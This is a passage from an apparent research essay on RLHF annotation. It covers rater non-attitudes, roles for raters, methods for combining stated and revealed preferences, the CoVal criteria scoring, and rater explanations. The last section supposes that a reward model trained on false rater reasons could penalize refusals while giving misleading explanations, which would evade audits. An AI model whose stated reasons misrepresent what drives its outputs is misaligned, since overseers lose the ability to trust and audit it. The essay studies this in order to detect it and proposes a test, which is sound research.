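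| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The task failed, for example because the rater didn't read the response | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, perhaps not fully formed | Train on it, and represent disagreement between raters |

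They classified 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person gave an identical prompt and response scores at least 15 points apart. They counted 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. Since they looked only at contradictory scores, these figures don't measure how common non-attitudes are among all labels. They also report that the type of content strongly predicted the category, but this is partly true by definition, because they used content to separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences.

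One rater scored the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer can seem either balanced or evasive. If the rater had written "balanced" the first time and "evasive" the second, each reason would have fitted its score. A label and a reason given together can therefore agree without reflecting a settled view.

If the question helps create the preference, a researcher has to choose the conditions for asking it. I would give the rater the relevant facts, enough time, and the best case for each label, then ask again later. An answer that stays the same deserves more weight than a quick label or reason.

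Excluding inconsistent raters is a cruder solution, and it can also shift the labels overall. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others makes the labels stricter. Some of this gap may come from the scale, because a rater who scores most prompts near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

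### What the label is for

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers should first decide what role raters play. Raters may extend the developer's own judgment to new cases, supply evidence, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. The last column of this table is our own application of his distinction:

| Role | What the rater contributes | If her reason and label disagree |
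|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the developer would have said | Use whichever matches the developer's judgment, or overrule both |
| Evidence about facts | Knowledge, such as whether a dose is toxic | Check the reason, and drop the label if it depends on a false belief |
| Evidence about community standards | What people like her find offensive | Prefer her own reaction to a reason that recites the policy |
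| Authority | A vote on how the system should behave | Ask which of the two she means as her vote |

Coyne thinks a lone rater has no authority over a developer, and that raters have it only as part of a random or representative group, and probably only with the developer's consent. Most paid raters don't meet these conditions. So even if a rater's considered statement is the best evidence of what she endorses, the developer may not be obliged to follow it.

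Unclear roles can cause raters' labels and reasons to disagree. Coyne cites the instructions for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, in which OpenAI told raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". That leaves open whether raters should apply company policy, the community's standards or their own. A rater might base her label on her own reaction and her explanation on company policy without making a mistake in either.

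Raters give different scores for harm to themselves and harm to others. In *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 637 people rated AI-generated images on a scale from 0 to 4. Men's average ratings were 0.77 for harm to themselves and 1.13 for harm to others, and women's were 0.98 and 1.21. If raters are asked only "How harmful is this?", each has to choose which kind of harm to rate.

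Coyne proposes collecting separate labels for different kinds of question. "Unsafe" can mean that a dose is toxic, which is a question of fact, or that a joke is offensive, which depends on a community's standards. He would leave some political questions to a representative panel. This would probably prevent many mismatches, although someone still has to decide how much each label counts.

He also warns against developers who select raters for agreement with the company but claim that the public or independent experts made the decision. Following labels when they suit the company and reasons when they don't would be just as misleading. A developer should decide whether to follow labels or reasons for each kind of question before seeing where they conflict.

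### Estimating from statements and choices together

A researcher can sometimes use stated reasons without believing them. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the same hidden traits affect what people say they would do and what they actually do. The statements can be biased, and the method doesn't need to model the form of the bias, as long as people with different relevant traits give different answers.

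Suppose 100 raters can choose whether to work on a queue of violent requests, and the lenient ones are more willing to do so. Beforehand, each rater estimates how often she would mark a refusal in that queue unsafe:

| Stated chance of "unsafe" | All raters | Raters who chose the queue | Share they actually marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 10 | 60% |
| 30% | 50 | 40 | 10% |

The statements predict that all 100 raters would mark 60% of the refusals unsafe on average. If everyone in the queue labels the same number of items, the actual labels give only 20%, because most of the strict raters stayed away. The method takes the actual rate for each stated answer and weights it by that answer's share among all raters:

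μ = Σ (share of all raters who gave answer p) × (share of "unsafe" labels from raters in the queue who gave answer p)

This gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%. Both groups overstated their strictness, but their answers still separated strict raters from lenient ones.

If every rater had recited the written policy, they would all have given the same answer and the estimate would have stayed at 20%. The method also needs some raters of each kind in the queue. A researcher who can assign items at random doesn't need this correction.

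An anonymous survey may encourage honest answers, but the researcher can't link those answers to labels and so gets only a range. The ten strict raters might have marked everything unsafe and the 40 lenient ones nothing, or the strict raters might have marked nothing unsafe and the lenient ones 25%. Both possibilities fit the overall rate of 20%, so the estimate for all raters lies between 12.5% and 50%.

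Méango and colleagues applied the method to health and retirement. People's stated plans implied that poor health would raise their chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Their actual decisions showed a smaller effect, and the combined estimates were close to that smaller effect. In this case, most of the gap seems to come from people mispredicting their own behaviour.

### Criteria and rankings from the same people

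*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a project at OpenAI, collected reasons and choices together. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each saw up to 20 prompts on contested subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own.

The researchers used these criteria to score responses. For each criterion it meets, a response earns the criterion's average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated 6 on average is worth 6 × 2 = 12 points. One that a single person wrote and rated 10 is worth 10, so one person's high rating can count almost as much as a lower average rating from 16 people.

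On the original responses, the order of the scores matched the group's ranking on 61% of pairs. A shorter list of up to four compatible criteria per prompt matched on 58%, and guessing would match on half. Hitzig and colleagues call this a substantial signal, but 61% is only about 3.7 of the six pairs for each prompt, compared with three by guessing. People wrote and rated these criteria just after ranking the same responses, so one might have expected a closer match.

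The weak match doesn't show that participants misunderstood themselves. The criteria were incomplete, the ready-made ones may have influenced the answers, and the scoring formula is one of many possible ones. Comparing each person's criteria with that person's own ranking would be a more direct test, but Hitzig and colleagues don't report how well the two match.

In a follow-up with new responses, the scores predicted individual choices a little over 60% of the time and matched the group's order on about 75% of pairs. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier one, because the responses differed in number and kind. Each person ranked an original response against two rewrites, one written to fit the criteria. If people generally preferred the rewrites, the scores could match their rankings without capturing what they valued.

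Even so, readable criteria let people argue about what a score should include. One criterion for responses to a parent who wanted to talk to a child about being gay was to encourage an expression of unconditional love. Someone who objects to that criterion can remove it and see whether the ranking of models changes, but they wouldn't know what to remove if they had only the rankings.

### What imperfect reasons can add

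Wang and colleagues also let raters comment on the images, and 5,372 comments revealed concerns outside the task's categories of bias, violence and sexual content. Raters wrote about fear, sadness and possible trauma. Some thought a distorted face showed pain, while others dismissed the distortion as a harmless glitch. A policy team could use such comments to decide whether a safety policy should cover distortion.

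The comments also help diagnose why raters judge the prompt instead of the image. One rater wrote that the image wasn't harmful, "but the prompt definitely is. Yikes". This rater could tell the image from the prompt, so repeating the instruction would be pointless. If they had still marked the image harmful, the next step would be to ask whether the prompt should count.

A third of the raters left no comments, while 90 of the 637 left more than 20 each and so wrote at least 35% of the total. A concern that comes up often may therefore come from a few raters who comment a lot. The comments are better for finding possible gaps in a policy than for counting how many raters care about those gaps.

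OpenAI compared the judgments of more than 1,000 members of the public with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Some disagreements pointed to unclear wording, and others led to proposals for internal review. OpenAI adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility.

Explanations also contain stable information about the people who write them. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four people who had judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their answers. After they reduced the influence of the sentences being judged, a classifier identified who wrote a single label and explanation 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With 50 labels and explanations from the same person, accuracy rose to 96.4%.

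This consistency doesn't make the explanations true. Features such as length and the use of words like "may" were enough to identify the author of a single explanation about half the time, so much of the signal is probably writing style. Removing names from a set of explanations may therefore not keep the writers anonymous.

### Training on reasons that don't match the labels

No one seems to have directly tested what a model learns from reasons that contradict their labels. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two small models to reproduce each person's labels and explanations, and the models became recognizably similar to the person they imitated. But the researchers didn't test whether the explanations gave the real causes of the labels, and their task was unrelated to safety.

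A model trained this way could learn the mismatch between reasons and labels. If a rater penalizes refusals of harmful requests but writes that she looked only at the response, the model may learn to penalize those refusals and give the same explanation. Training on her explanations would then make the model's labels harder to audit. Leaving the reasons out doesn't solve everything, because reward models can pick up labelling artifacts and unintended biases from the preference data, as Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*.

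A researcher could test this by generating labels from a known rule that penalizes such refusals. One model would train on the labels alone, another on the labels with true reasons, and a third on the labels with false reasons, in which the rater claims to judge only the response. Testing the models on new refusals would show whether the false reasons changed the third model's labels or only its explanations. Until someone runs such a test, I would keep most reasons for audits and train only on reasons supported by counterfactual edits.
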